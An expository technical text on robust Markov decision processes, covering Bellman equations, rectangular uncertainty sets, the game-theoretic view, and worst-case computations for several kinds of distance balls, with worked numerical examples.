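# Robust Markov decision processes: planning and learning against the worst model in an uncertainty set

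## Markov decision processes and the problem of a wrong model

A Markov decision process (MDP) is the standard mathematical model of sequential decisions whose outcomes depend partly on chance. Operations researchers use it to manage inventories and replace worn equipment, and it is the basic setting for reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program learns from rewards. Computing a good plan requires the probability of every consequence of every action. These probabilities are usually estimated from limited data, so they contain errors, and a plan that is optimal for the estimates can do badly under the true probabilities. A robust MDP replaces the single estimate with a set of plausible models, and its solution is the plan with the best worst-case result over that set.

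### States, actions and policies

At each step, a Markov decision process is in one of finitely many states. The decision maker picks an action and collects a reward, and the process moves to its next state. The transition kernel P gives the probability P(s′ | s, a) of moving to state s′ after action a in state s. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the process got there.

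Take a machine that is either working or broken.

| State | Action | Reward | Next state |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Working | Run hard | 10 | Broken with probability 0.1, otherwise working |
| Working | Run gently | 9 | Working |
| Broken | Repair | 0 | Working |

The 0.1 is an estimate from past records. The zero chance of breaking under gentle running is also an estimate, based on the machine never having broken that way in the data.

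A policy is a rule for choosing actions. A history-dependent policy may use everything that has happened so far, while a stationary policy uses only the current state. Either kind can be deterministic, choosing one action, or randomized, assigning a probability to each action. Simple policies have practical advantages. Grand-Clément (2026) points out in *Robust Markov Decision Processes* that a history-dependent policy may require a record of the whole past, and that a doctor would struggle to explain a treatment picked by a random number generator.

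Rewards that come later count for less. A reward t steps ahead counts γ^t times its face value, where the discount factor γ is at least 0 and below 1. The return of a policy is the expected sum of its discounted rewards, and its value function V gives the return from each possible starting state. Suppose a policy earns r per step while the machine works, the machine breaks with probability q per step, and γ is 0.9. Then

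V(working) = r + 0.9 × [(1 − q) × V(working) + q × V(broken)]

V(broken) = 0 + 0.9 × V(working)

and substituting the second line into the first gives V(working) = r / (0.1 + 0.09q). Running hard is worth 10/0.109, or 91.7. Running gently is worth 9/0.1, or 90. On these estimates the machine should run hard, though the advantage is under 2%.

We can also compute a policy's return from its occupancy measure, the discounted frequency with which it visits each state-action pair. Starting from a working machine, the hard policy makes 9.17 discounted visits to "working, run hard" and 0.83 to "broken, repair". The visits sum to 1/(1 − γ) = 10, and 9.17 visits with a reward of 10 each give the same return of 91.7 as before. The return is linear in the occupancy measure, so linear programming can solve an ordinary MDP. But the occupancy measure depends on the kernel, so it is awkward to use when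 the kernel is uncertain.

### The Bellman equation and value iteration

The machine has only two sensible policies to compare. A problem with 64 states and two actions has 2^64 stationary deterministic policies, about 18 billion billion, and nobody can check them one at a time. Dynamic programming gets around this with the Bellman equation, which the best achievable values must satisfy in every state:

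V(s) = max over actions a of [ r(s, a) + γ × Σ P(s′ | s, a) × V(s′) ]

where the sum runs over next states s′. For the working machine, the hard option on the right-hand side comes to 10 + 0.9 × (0.9 × 91.74 + 0.1 × 82.57) = 91.74, where 82.57 is the value of a broken machine. The gentle option comes to 9 + 0.9 × 91.74 = 91.57. The larger number matches the left-hand side, so the equation holds and running hard is optimal.

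Value iteration solves the equation by starting from any guess and applying the right-hand side repeatedly. Starting from zero, the value of the working machine rises to 10, 18.1, 25.5 and so on. Suppose two guesses differ by at most d in any state. The expected next values then also differ by at most d. Discounting reduces that difference to at most γd, and taking the best action cannot increase it. Because γ is less than 1, the update is a contraction, so it has exactly one fixed point, the optimal value function, and repeated updates converge to it. In the machine example, the error after t rounds is at most 91.7 × 0.9^t, so 43 rounds bring it below 1.

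Choosing a maximizing action in each state then yields a stationary, deterministic policy that is optimal from every starting state, and no history-dependent policy does better. Much of the theory of robust MDPs is about which of these properties still hold when the kernel is uncertain.

### Planning on an estimated model

Practitioners usually count transitions in past records, treat the frequencies as probabilities, and solve the Bellman equation as if these probabilities were exact. The best single estimate of the kernel and rewards is called the nominal model, and the machine's nominal value is 91.7.

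The maximum in the Bellman equation tends to select actions whose values are overestimated, because it picks the action with the highest estimate. Suppose three actions are all truly worth zero, and each has an independent, normally distributed estimate with mean zero and standard deviation 1. Each estimate is right on average, but the highest of the three averages 0.85. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named this effect, in which the chosen option's true value falls short of its estimate on average even when each estimate is unbiased.

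Mannor, Simester and colleagues (2007), in *Bias and Variance Approximation in Value Function Estimates*, measured the effect of estimation error on value estimates using records from a mail-order catalog firm. The data covered 1.72 million customers and 164 million observations, each of one customer in one mailing period. The researchers sorted customers into 64 states by how recently they had bought, how much and at what prices. The action was whether to mail a catalog. For the firm's existing policy, estimation error was mostly noise. The estimates averaged $28.65 per customer over 250 subsamples, compared with $28.54 from the full data, and the difference was not statistically significant.

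The results were different when the policy was optimized. A policy computed from 1% of the data, about 1.6 million observations, looked better on that data than on the rest by an average of 6.3% of the true optimum. The true optimum was $33.59, so the planner's forecast was about $2.10 too high on average, while the most that any policy could gain over the firm's existing one was about $5.

Testing the policy on fresh data removes this bias from the forecast but does not improve the policy, which was already fitted to the errors. When Mannor and colleagues planned on a fifth of the data, with a discount factor of 0.98, the resulting policies fell short of the true optimum by an average of 0.87%. That loss is small, but the problem had only 64 states and the database was enormous. They doubted that any general procedure could remove the loss, because it results from information missing from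 the data.

Errors in the kernel also compound over time. Misjudging every reward by ε shifts a policy's value by at most ε/(1 − γ). A wrong transition probability does more harm because it puts the process in the wrong state, which makes all later rewards wrong too. Suppose the error in each row of the kernel is at most δ in total variation distance, which is half the sum of absolute differences between two probability distributions. If rewards lie between 0 and R, the values of any two states differ by at most R/(1 − γ), so each step's error changes the value by at most δR/(1 − γ) before discounting. Adding up the discounted steps gives a total error of at most γδR/(1 − γ)². The factor multiplying δR is 90 at a discount factor of 0.9 and 9,900 at 0.99.

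That is a worst-case bound, and the errors in the catalog data were milder. For the firm's existing policy, in samples of about 1.6 million observations, the average bias rose from 0.12% of the value at a discount factor of 0.5 to 2.38% at 0.996, and the standard deviation rose from 3.57% to 5.26%. More data reduced the standard deviation slowly. *Bias and Variance in Value Function Estimation* (Mannor, Simester and colleagues, 2004), an earlier study of the same firm, found a standard deviation of 5.1% with 1.5 million transactions and 2.9% with 16 million.

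Mistakes do less harm in the machine example, because a repair takes one step and a breakdown lowers the return by only about 9. Even so, a small error in the model can change which policy is optimal. Assuming gentle running never breaks the machine, it is the better policy if hard running breaks it with probability above 0.123. If the estimate of 0.1 had come from 100 runs, its standard error would be 0.03, so a true rate of 0.13 would be unsurprising. The estimate of 90 for the gentle policy can also be wrong. If the reward is known, that estimate can be too high but never too low, because the true break probability cannot be below zero.

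### The maximum of the minimum

Mannor and Xu (2019), in *Data-Driven Methods for Markov Decision Problems with Parameter Uncertainty*, recommend robust optimization against both troubles, the suboptimal policy and the rosy forecast. Write R(π, P) for the return of policy π under kernel P, and let the uncertainty set 𝒫 contain every kernel the policy must withstand. It might hold, for example, all kernels within a given distance, the radius, of the nominal one. The robust objective is

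max over policies π of [ min over kernels P in 𝒫 of R(π, P) ]

The inner minimum is the robust value of the policy. If the true kernel is in the set, the true return is at least the robust value. A set built from data to contain the true kernel with 95% probability therefore gives a lower bound on the true return that holds with at least 95% probability. The usefulness of this bound depends on choosing a set that is large enough to contain the true kernel but not so large that the bound is needlessly pessimistic.

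Iyengar (2002), in *Robust dynamic programming*, describes the formula as a game in which the decision maker chooses a policy, and an adversary observes the policy and then picks the model that minimizes the return. The game is zero-sum because the two sides have exactly opposed interests. The adversary, which many papers call nature, is a way of describing the minimum in the formula and does not imply that the world is hostile.

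In the formula above, the adversary commits to one kernel before play begins, while the policy may depend on what has happened so far. Grand-Clément gives an example in which this dependence on history makes a large difference. The player chooses between two buttons, one of which leads to a room with reward 1 and the other to a room with reward 0, and returns to the buttons after either room. The uncertainty set contains two kernels, one for each way of wiring the buttons. The best stationary policy is to press at random every time, which has a value of 2.37 at a discount factor of 0.9. With a history-dependent policy, the player can press at random once, see which room follows, and from then on press the button that leads to the reward, which raises the value to 4.29. Memory gives no such advantage in an ordinary MDP, because the kernel is already known.

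*Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices* distinguishes stationary uncertainty, where the adversary picks the kernel once, from time-varying uncertainty, where it may pick again at every step. Stationary uncertainty is the more realistic assumption, since the data usually come from a process that doesn't change, but the stationary problem seems hard to solve over a finite horizon. The time-varying problem can be solved with a form of dynamic programming. Because the extra freedom can only help the adversary, the time-varying value is a lower bound on the stationary value.

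Bayesian adjustment is an alternative to robustness when the model is doubtful. Smith and Winkler propose starting from a prior distribution over the unknown values and shrinking each estimate toward it, which avoids the pessimism of planning for the worst case. Nilim and El Ghaoui object that in an MDP this method requires a complete prior distribution over transition matrices, which people rarely have. A robust planner needs only an uncertainty set, though the answer can also be sensitive to the choice of set.

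### Origins

MDPs took shape in the late 1940s and 1950s, and by August 1963 Silver (1963) was working at MIT on the problem of a wrong model, in *Markovian Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Probabilities or Rewards*. Histories of robust MDPs usually begin a decade later with Satia and Lave (1973), in *Markovian Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Probabilities*. They stated the max-min problem as a game and solved it with variants of policy iteration, which alternates between evaluating a policy and improving it. They also treated the optimistic max-max version and a Bayesian one.

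Later work described the uncertainty in different ways. White and Eldeib (1994), in *Markov Decision Processes with Imprecise Transition Probabilities*, describe each row of the kernel with a finite list of linear inequalities, which suits both confidence limits and verbal statements of likelihood. Givan, Leach and Dean (2000), in *Bounded-parameter Markov decision processes*, put upper and lower bounds on every transition probability and reward. Computer scientists who verify software and hardware had a related model, the interval Markov chain, and Suilen, Badings and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, trace robust MDPs back to both models.

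The modern theory dates from two 2005 journal papers: the published version of Iyengar's report, and Nilim and El Ghaoui's *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices*. Iyengar complained that earlier authors never explained how to construct their uncertainty sets, and that solving their models took at least ten times the work of ordinary dynamic programming. Nilim and El Ghaoui argued that the interval bounds used in earlier work describe statistical error poorly and lead to overcautious policies. Both papers built their sets from statistical confidence regions and showed that robustness then adds little computation.

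Iyengar credits Nilim and El Ghaoui with the computational results but says that they wrote down a robust Bellman equation without proving that its solution is the robust value. The proof needs a condition that he took from economics and called rectangularity. Under this condition, the adversary's choice at one state-action pair does not limit its choices at any other state-action pair.

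## Rectangular uncertainty sets and the robust Bellman equation

Iyengar's condition is now called sa-rectangularity. For each state-action pair (s, a), let 𝒫_sa be a set of plausible distributions over next states. The uncertainty set 𝒫 is sa-rectangular if it is the Cartesian product of these sets, so that picking any one distribution from each 𝒫_sa gives a kernel in 𝒫.

An s-rectangular set can include constraints that link the next-state distributions of different actions in the same state. For each state s, let 𝒫_s be a set of blocks, where a block lists one next-state distribution for each action in s. The set 𝒫 is s-rectangular if it is the Cartesian product of the sets 𝒫_s, so the adversary picks a block in each state independently of its picks in other states. Every sa-rectangular set is also s-rectangular.

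Grand-Clément gives an equivalent test, which combines the blocks for some states from one kernel in the set with the blocks for the remaining states from another. The set is s-rectangular exactly when the resulting kernel always belongs to it. A separate limit on the distance from the nominal model at each state-action pair gives an sa-rectangular set, and a limit on the total distance within each state gives an s-rectangular one. A single limit on the total distance across the whole kernel gives a coupled set, because a larger deviation in one state reduces the deviation allowed in the others.

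### Demand that cannot react to the order

Suppose a shop orders perishable stock every morning, before it knows whether the day will be quiet or busy. It makes no profit if it orders a lot on a quiet day, because of the waste, or too little on a busy day, because of the cost of turning customers away.

| Order | Profit on a quiet day | Profit on a busy day |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Small | 4 | 0 |
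| Large | 0 | 8 |

The state records whether the previous day was quiet or busy, so the reward depends on the next state and we write it r(s, a, s′). The shop knows only that the probability q of a busy day lies between 0.2 and 0.6.

With an sa-rectangular set, the adversary can pick a different q for each order. It sets q to 0.6 for the small order and 0.2 for the large one, so either order earns 1.6 a day, or 16 in total at a discount factor of 0.9. This model assumes that a larger order reduces demand, which makes no sense if customers never see the order.

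An s-rectangular set can require the same q for both orders. If the shop then orders small with probability 2/3 and large with probability 1/3, its expected profit is (2/3) × 4 × (1 − q) + (1/3) × 8 × q, which equals 2.67 for every q. The total is 26.7, two-thirds more than under the sa-rectangular set, though the range of q is the same. The s-rectangular set still lets q differ between the day after a quiet day and the day after a busy one, since requiring a single q for both would couple the states.

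### The robust Bellman operator

The robust Bellman update replaces the expected next value with its minimum over the uncertainty set. Let T be the operator that applies this update in every state, and assume that 𝒫 is closed, so that the minimum exists. For an s-rectangular set,

(TV)(s) = max over action probabilities π(a | s) of [ min over blocks P in 𝒫_s of Σ π(a | s) × P(s′ | s, a) × (r(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)) ]

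where the sum runs over actions a and next states s′. How hard the inner minimum is to compute depends on the shape of the set.

For an sa-rectangular set, the adversary can minimize each action's term separately. The planner then faces a weighted average of fixed numbers, one per action, and gets the most by putting all the weight on the largest. The operator becomes

(TV)(s) = max over actions a of [ min over distributions p in 𝒫_sa of Σ p(s′) × (r(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)) ]

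T is a contraction for the same reason as in an ordinary MDP. If V and W differ by at most d in every state, then for any fixed action probabilities and kernel, the sums computed from V and W differ by at most γd. Taking the minimum over blocks and then the maximum cannot increase this bound. T therefore has exactly one fixed point, V*, and repeated updates converge to it.

This argument did not use the product structure, so the same operator still has a unique fixed point for a coupled set if we take 𝒫_s to be all the blocks that occur in some kernel of the set. But that fixed point may not be the robust value of any policy.

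### Why the fixed point is the robust value

Removing the maximum from T gives an operator that evaluates a fixed stationary policy π against the worst block in each state. We call its fixed point V^π. For any kernel P in 𝒫, one step under P is worth at least as much as one step under the worst block, so applying the ordinary update for π and P to V^π doesn't lower any state's value. Further updates don't lower any state's value either, because higher next values never reduce the current one. These updates converge to the true value of π under P, so V^π is a lower bound on that value for every kernel in the set.

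The bound is exact because 𝒫 is a Cartesian product, so combining a minimizing block from each state gives a kernel that belongs to 𝒫. V^π satisfies the ordinary Bellman equation for π under this kernel, so the value of π under this kernel is V^π. In a coupled set, the combined kernel may lie outside 𝒫, in which case V^π can be too pessimistic.

Applying T to V^π cannot lower it, because T takes the best action probabilities in each state. Repeating the update shows that V* is at least V^π. A policy that uses maximizing action probabilities in every state has robust value V*, so V* is the best robust value of any stationary policy, and the same policy achieves it from every starting state.

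To cover history-dependent policies as well, we look for a kernel in 𝒫 under which no policy earns more than V*. Suppose that in each state, swapping the maximum and the minimum in T does not change the result. Then the adversary can choose a block in each state under which every action has value at most V*(s), and the product structure again lets it combine these blocks into a kernel P* in 𝒫. Under P*, V* solves the ordinary Bellman equation. Memory does not raise the optimal value in an ordinary MDP, so no policy earns more than V* under P*, and therefore none has a robust value above V*.

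For an sa-rectangular set, the swap always works because the worst distribution for each action doesn't depend on the probabilities the planner assigns to the actions. For an s-rectangular set, the swap relies on the minimax theorem, which requires 𝒫_s to be convex, meaning that any weighted average of two blocks in the set is also in the set. Grand-Clément points out that standard minimax theorems do not apply directly to the return R(π, P), which may be neither concave in the policy nor convex in the kernel. They do apply to a single state with V held fixed, because the expression is then linear in the policy and the kernel separately.

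The existence of P* also proves strong duality:

max over π of [ min over P of R(π, P) ] = min over P of [ max over π of R(π, P) ]

The planner does no better by choosing after the adversary than before it. Every robust-optimal policy is also optimal for the worst kernel P*, but planning as if P* were certain can give a policy that is not robust-optimal. In the shop, P* has q = 1/3, and both orders then earn 2.67 a day. Always ordering small is therefore optimal for P*, but it earns only 1.6 a day under its own worst kernel.

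### The machine with uncertain break probabilities

In the machine example, suppose the break probability can rise by up to 0.3 under hard running and 0.05 under gentle running. The two increases are independent, so the uncertainty set is sa-rectangular. A broken machine is worth less than a working one, so the adversary raises both probabilities to their limits, 0.4 and 0.05.

| Policy | Nominal value | Robust value |
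| --- | --- | --- |
| Run hard | 91.7 | 10 / (0.1 + 0.09 × 0.4) = 73.5 |
| Run gently | 90.0 | 9 / (0.1 + 0.09 × 0.05) = 86.1 |

The values V(working) = 86.12 and V(broken) = 0.9 × 86.12 = 77.51 satisfy the robust Bellman equation. The gentle option gives 9 + 0.9 × (0.95 × 86.12 + 0.05 × 77.51) = 86.12, which matches V(working). The hard option gives only 10 + 0.9 × (0.6 × 86.12 + 0.4 × 77.51) = 84.41, so the robust planner runs the machine gently. Compared with running it hard, this lowers the return by 1.7 if the nominal model is right, but raises the guaranteed return by 12.6.

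### When the best policy is randomized

The machine's robust policy is deterministic, as the simplified operator for sa-rectangular sets implies. In the shop with a common q, ordering small every day or large every day guarantees 1.6 a day, while the randomized policy guarantees 2.67. Randomizing helps because the adversary must choose q before knowing which order the shop has drawn. If a competitor could see the order and respond to it, the sa-rectangular set would be the right model and randomizing would not help.

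The optimal action probabilities can be irrational. Grand-Clément constructs a convex s-rectangular problem with two states, two actions and a discount factor of 1/2 in which the optimal policy takes one action with probability √3 − 1, about 0.73. An ordinary MDP with rational inputs always has an optimal policy with rational probabilities. The difference matters little in practice because the algorithms compute approximate solutions anyway.

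He also shows that if the uncertainty set 𝒫_s has dimension k, some optimal policy randomizes among at most k + 1 actions in state s. The shop's uncertainty is a single number, q, so it would need at most two order sizes even if the supplier offered a hundred.

### Convexity and the value of learning

The two-button example from the previous section shows what can happen without convexity. Its uncertainty set is s-rectangular because only the state with the buttons is uncertain. The set is not sa-rectangular, because one button's destination determines the other's, and it is not convex, because it contains the two wirings but no mixture of them.

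The fixed point of T gives 2.37, the value of the best stationary policy, but the policy that learns from its first transition earns 4.29. Strong duality also fails, because a planner who knew the true kernel from the start would earn 4.74 under either kernel.

Adding every mixture of the two kernels makes the set convex. The set then includes a kernel under which each button leads to each room with probability 1/2. A policy cannot learn anything useful under that kernel, and every policy earns 2.37. The best stationary policy is still worth 2.37, because against a stationary policy the adversary minimizes a linear function in each state and gains nothing from the mixtures. The convex set makes the problem easier to solve, but the kernels it adds may be impossible. A planner who is sure that the wiring is one of the two originals gives up 1.92 by using the convex set.

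### Robust MDPs as games

Robust MDPs are closely related to stochastic games, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953. In a stochastic game, two players choose actions in each state, and their choices jointly determine the reward and the distribution of the next state.

An sa-rectangular robust MDP corresponds to a game of perfect information, in which the players take turns and see each other's moves. The planner picks action a in state s, and the game moves to an intermediate position (s, a). The adversary then picks a distribution from 𝒫_sa, and the next state is drawn from it. Each step of the MDP becomes two moves in the game, so the discount factor per move is √γ. Such discounted games have optimal strategies that are stationary and deterministic.

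With a convex s-rectangular set, the game is concurrent, meaning that the planner picks an action and the adversary picks a block at the same time. Each state therefore contains a small game like rock-paper-scissors, where a predictable player loses. The adversary in a stochastic game may also randomize and use the history of play, but neither helps it here. Drawing a block at random has the same effect as choosing the average block, which a convex set contains, and the discounted game has stationary optimal strategies for both players.

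Results about games do not always carry over to robust MDPs when the objective changes from the discounted return to the long-run average reward. Grand-Clément uses the game connection to show that the average-reward problem also has a stationary deterministic solution if the uncertainty set is sa-rectangular and finite. For s-rectangular sets, both players in the corresponding games may need to use the full history, including each other's past choices. The adversary in a robust MDP commits to one kernel and cannot play such a strategy, so the best-known theorem about these games does not settle the robust problem.

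### An adversary that changes the kernel over time

If the uncertainty set is s-rectangular, an adversary that can pick a new kernel at every step can do no more harm to a stationary policy than one that must keep the same kernel throughout. With the policy fixed, the adversary faces an ordinary MDP in which its actions at state s are the blocks in 𝒫_s and its reward is the planner's loss. Ordinary MDPs have stationary optimal policies, so the adversary can do its worst by picking one block per state and keeping it. If the set is sa-rectangular, or convex and s-rectangular, the planner also has a stationary optimal policy, and the robust value is the same against both adversaries.

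Nilim and El Ghaoui treated the time-varying value as a lower bound on the stationary one. In these discounted, infinite-horizon problems, the two are equal. Over a finite horizon, the time-varying value can be strictly lower because the best policy depends on the number of steps left, so the adversary may do better with different kernels at different stages than with one fixed kernel.

The two-button example shows that convexity matters here too. If the adversary can rewire the buttons before every press, the agent cannot use earlier transitions to predict the next one, and the value falls from 4.29 back to 2.37.

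When an uncertainty set couples the states, the adversary can also gain by changing kernels over time. Grand-Clément describes a process with two states and one action, which pays 1 whenever the process stays in the same state. One kernel sends both states to the first state, the other sends both to the second, and the uncertainty set contains these kernels and all their mixtures. An adversary can alternate between the two kernels to make the process change state at every step, which keeps the return at zero. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a start in the first state, the worst fixed kernel gives a return of about 4.99.

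The planner's problem also depends on when the adversary picks the kernel for each step. If it picks after seeing both the state and the action, it can choose a distribution separately for each pair, so the planner in effect faces the smallest sa-rectangular set that contains 𝒫. If it sees the state but not the action, the planner in effect faces the smallest s-rectangular set that contains 𝒫. In both cases a stationary policy is optimal, and its value is the fixed point of T for the larger set.

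An adversary that chooses before seeing the state must act on its beliefs about the state, so its task is a partially observable MDP. If instead the planner cannot see the state, the theory in this section no longer applies directly, because the planner's beliefs depend on the unknown kernel that the adversary controls.

### Random kernels

In 2010, Xu and Mannor proposed a distributionally robust MDP, using the term in an older sense than the one now common in reinforcement learning. In their model the kernel is itself random, and the planner knows only that its distribution belongs to some set. Under that distribution, the transition probabilities at different states are independent. Nature draws a new kernel at every step, and the planner never sees it.

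Grand-Clément shows that this problem reduces to a robust MDP because only the mean kernel affects the return. For example, suppose the machine's break probability is drawn at each step and is equally likely to be 0.05 or 0.15. The machine then breaks 10% of the time, exactly as it would with a fixed probability of 0.1. The means of all the allowed distributions form an s-rectangular set. If that set is closed and convex, solving the ordinary robust MDP over it solves the original problem, whether or not the adversary can choose a new distribution at every step.

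The same reduction works when the planner has several sample kernels and allows any distribution within a given Wasserstein distance of them. This distance measures how far probability must move to turn one distribution into another. The resulting set consists of averages of slightly shifted samples, so every kernel in it is within the allowed distance of the samples' average.

The reduction depends on nature drawing a new kernel at every step. If nature draws one kernel at the start and keeps it, past transitions carry information about future ones, so a policy with memory can do better. The mean kernel also no longer determines the return.

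### Why other sets fail

Many researchers have looked for sets that are less pessimistic than rectangular ones but still allow dynamic programming. Grand-Clément, Si and Wang (2024), in *Dynamic Programming—Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes*, proved that no such sets exist in general. Their 2025 paper, *Tractable Robust Markov Decision Processes*, proves that a closed convex set is s-rectangular if and only if the fixed-point equation gives the correct robust value of every stationary policy for all rewards, discount factors and starting distributions.

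The proof above gives one direction. For the other, suppose a closed convex set is not s-rectangular. Then we can combine blocks from different kernels in the set into a kernel P′ that lies outside it. Because the set is convex, some linear function of the kernel is strictly lower at P′ than anywhere in the set. We use the coefficients of this function as the rewards r(s, a, s′), set the discount factor to zero, and make the starting state and the policy uniformly random. The return is then this linear function, up to a constant factor. Dynamic programming minimizes in each state separately, so its answer is no higher than the return under P′. Every kernel in the set gives a strictly higher return, so dynamic programming underestimates the worst-case return over the set.

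Grand-Clément's notes extend the result from evaluating policies to optimizing them. They also show that if there are at least two states and two actions, and a closed convex set is not s-rectangular, then for some rewards and discount factor no single policy is optimal from every starting distribution.

The proof relies on rewards that depend on the next state. When rewards depend only on the current state and action, dynamic programming also works for some coupled sets. One example is the r-rectangular set, in which every row of the kernel is a known mixture of a few unknown distributions that the adversary chooses independently. But Grand-Clément and colleagues show that whenever dynamic programming works for such a coupled set, there is a rectangular set that gives each policy the same robust value as the coupled set does. The coupling may describe the uncertainty more accurately, but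 it can't make the guarantee less pessimistic unless the planner gives up this form of dynamic programming.

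## Computing the worst case for each shape of uncertainty set

With an sa-rectangular set, each round of value iteration requires one minimization per state-action pair. A problem with 100 states and 10 actions that takes 200 rounds requires 200,000 minimizations, so the method is practical only if each one is fast. The shape of the set determines how fast each minimization can be and which model errors the planner guards against.

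Fix a state-action pair. Let z(s′) = r(s, a, s′) + γV(s′) be the value of moving to state s′, and let p̄ be the nominal distribution over next states. The task is to compute

min over distributions p in 𝒫_sa of Σ p(s′) × z(s′)

An ordinary update uses p̄ itself and takes S multiplications, where S is the number of states. The running example has three next states with values (10, 6, 0) and nominal probabilities (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), so the nominal mean is 6.8.

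Most of the sets below contain every distribution within a given distance of p̄. *Sequential Decision-Making under Uncertainty* (Ou and Bi, 2024) calls such sets discrepancy-based, as opposed to sets that restrict a model's parameters or moments.

### Intervals and L-infinity balls

An interval set puts a lower and an upper bound on each probability. An L-infinity ball of radius δ is the special case where each probability stays within δ of its nominal value. With δ = 0.1, the three probabilities in the example can range over 0.4–0.6, 0.2–0.4 and 0.1–0.3.

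Suilen and colleagues give a simple algorithm for intervals. It first sets every probability to its lower bound, which in this example uses 0.7 and leaves 0.3 to assign. It then goes through the states from worst to best, raising each probability to its upper bound until the 0.3 runs out. The worst state gets 0.2 more and the middle one gets the remaining 0.1, which gives (0.4, 0.3, 0.3), with a mean of 5.8.

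*Strongly Polynomial Time Complexity of Policy Iteration for L∞ Robust MDPs* (Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) describes an equivalent method for L-infinity balls that starts from the nominal distribution. It sorts the states by value and places one pointer at the best state and another at the worst. It shifts probability from the better state to the worse one until either reaches its limit, then moves that state's pointer inward, and repeats this until the pointers meet. Sorting takes most of the time, on the order of S log S steps. A general linear programming solver takes on the order of S^3.5 steps times the number of bits in the input. If rewards do not depend on the next state, V needs to be sorted only once per round for all state-action pairs.

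The drawback of intervals is that they do not limit the total error. Suppose there are 100 equally likely next states and δ is 0.01. The adversary can double the probability of the worst 50 states and remove the best 50 entirely. This moves half the probability, although no single estimate is off by more than 0.01.

### Total variation balls

A total variation ball limits how much probability moves in total. The adversary moves probability from the best state to the worst, and if the best state runs out, it takes from the next best. In the example, a radius of 0.1 gives (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) and a mean of 5.8 again, because the two kinds of ball coincide when there are three outcomes. With a radius of 0.6, the adversary would take all 0.5 from the best state and 0.1 from the middle one, leaving a mean of 1.2. Many papers state the radius in L1 distance, which is twice the total variation distance.

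The same answer has a dual form, which replaces the search over distributions with a search over a single number α between the lowest and highest values:

worst case = max over α of [ Σ p̄(s′) × min(z(s′), α) − ρ × (α − min z) ]

The radius is ρ, and the best α is the value of the state from which the adversary is taking probability when its budget runs out. For ρ = 0.1, the best α is 10, and the formula gives 6.8 − 0.1 × 10 = 5.8. The dual uses only averages under the nominal distribution, which a learner can estimate from samples. Computing the worst case by sorting the values takes O(S log S) time.

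A weighted L1 ball can account for some estimates being more reliable than others by making changes to the more reliable probabilities use more of the budget. Suppose the worst outcome in the example has weight 5, the others have weight 1, and the L1 budget is 0.2. Each unit of probability moved from the best outcome to the worst lowers the mean by 10 and uses 6 units of budget, a reduction of 1.67 per unit of budget. Moving it from the best outcome to the middle one lowers the mean by 4 and uses 2 units, a reduction of 2 per unit. The adversary therefore moves 0.1 to the middle outcome, and the mean falls only to 6.4. With a much larger budget, it would move all of the best outcome's probability to the middle outcome, then move that same probability on to the worst.

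Ho, Petrik and Wiesemann, in *Partial Policy Iteration for L1-Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2021), handle these changes of direction with a homotopy method, which starts from a budget of zero and follows the worst distribution as the budget grows. The worst-case value falls along a series of straight segments, and on each segment probability moves from exactly one state to exactly one other. With equal weights, it always moves to the lowest-valued state, and the method takes S log S steps. With C distinct weights, the method takes about C times as many.

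### Chi-square balls

The chi-square distance is Σ (p − p̄)² / p̄, so a change of a given size costs more if the nominal probability is small. Write m and σ for the mean and standard deviation of z under p̄. Changing the distribution from p̄ to p changes the mean by Σ (p − p̄)(z − m), and by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality it cannot fall by more than σ√ρ. The distribution

p(s′) = p̄(s′) × [ 1 − (√ρ / σ) × (z(s′) − m) ]

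achieves that fall, so the worst case is m − σ√ρ as long as none of these probabilities is negative. In the example, σ is 3.82. A radius of 0.05 gives 6.8 − 3.82 × 0.224, or about 5.95, and the worst distribution is (0.406, 0.314, 0.280). Computing it takes a single pass over the states.

Above a radius of about 1.42, the formula would give the best outcome a negative probability. The general version caps the high values, as the total variation dual does:

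worst case = max over α of [ mean of min(z, α) − √(ρ × variance of min(z, α)) ]

with both the mean and the variance taken under p̄. Sorting the values again makes this quick to solve. A planner with a chi-square set pays a penalty in proportion to the standard deviation of the next value, so it prefers actions whose outcomes are predictable.

### Kullback-Leibler balls

The Kullback-Leibler divergence of p from p̄ is Σ p log(p / p̄), with natural logarithms. To find the worst distribution in a ball of radius ρ, we charge the adversary a price λ > 0 per unit of divergence and minimize

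Σ p(s′) × z(s′) + λ × [ Σ p(s′) × log(p(s′) / p̄(s′)) − ρ ]

over all distributions p. At the minimum, shifting a little probability between any two states must make no difference, so z(s′) + λ log(p(s′) / p̄(s′)) has the same value in every state. Solving for p gives

p(s′) = p̄(s′) × exp(−z(s′)/λ) / Σ p̄(x) × exp(−z(x)/λ)

where the sum runs over all next states x. This is an exponentially tilted distribution, which shrinks the probability of good outcomes and raises that of bad ones. Substituting it back gives a minimum of −λ log Σ p̄ exp(−z/λ) − λρ.

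For any λ, this number is a lower bound on the worst case, because the charge is zero or negative for every distribution inside the ball. The problem is convex, so the best such bound is exact:

worst case = max over λ > 0 of [ −λ × log Σ p̄(s′) × exp(−z(s′)/λ) − λρ ]

The function is concave in a single variable, so bisection finds its maximum, using on the order of S operations per step. In the example with ρ = 0.05, the best λ is about 12.9. Tilting multiplies the three probabilities by 0.74, 1.02 and 1.62, which gives (0.372, 0.305, 0.323) and a mean of about 5.55. Once ρ reaches −log 0.2, or about 1.61, the ball includes the distribution that puts all its probability on the worst outcome, and the worst case is 0.

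Reversing the divergence to Σ p̄ log(p̄ / p), also called Burg entropy, gives a different set. A ball around the observed frequencies then contains the distributions under which the data would not have been too unlikely. The worst distribution is proportional to p̄ / (z + c) for some constant c, which we can again find by bisection. With a radius of 0.05, c is about 8.2 and the mean is about 5.50.

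### Contamination sets

A contamination set treats the nominal model as right with probability 1 − ε at each step, while with probability ε anything can happen. It contains every distribution of the form (1 − ε)p̄ + εq, where q is arbitrary. The adversary makes q certain to pick the worst state, so

worst case = (1 − ε) × Σ p̄(s′) × z(s′) + ε × min z

With ε = 0.1, this is 0.9 × 6.8 + 0 = 6.12. A total variation ball of the same radius gives 5.8 because the adversary can take the full 0.1 of probability from the best outcome, whereas under contamination it is taken from every outcome in proportion to that outcome's probability.

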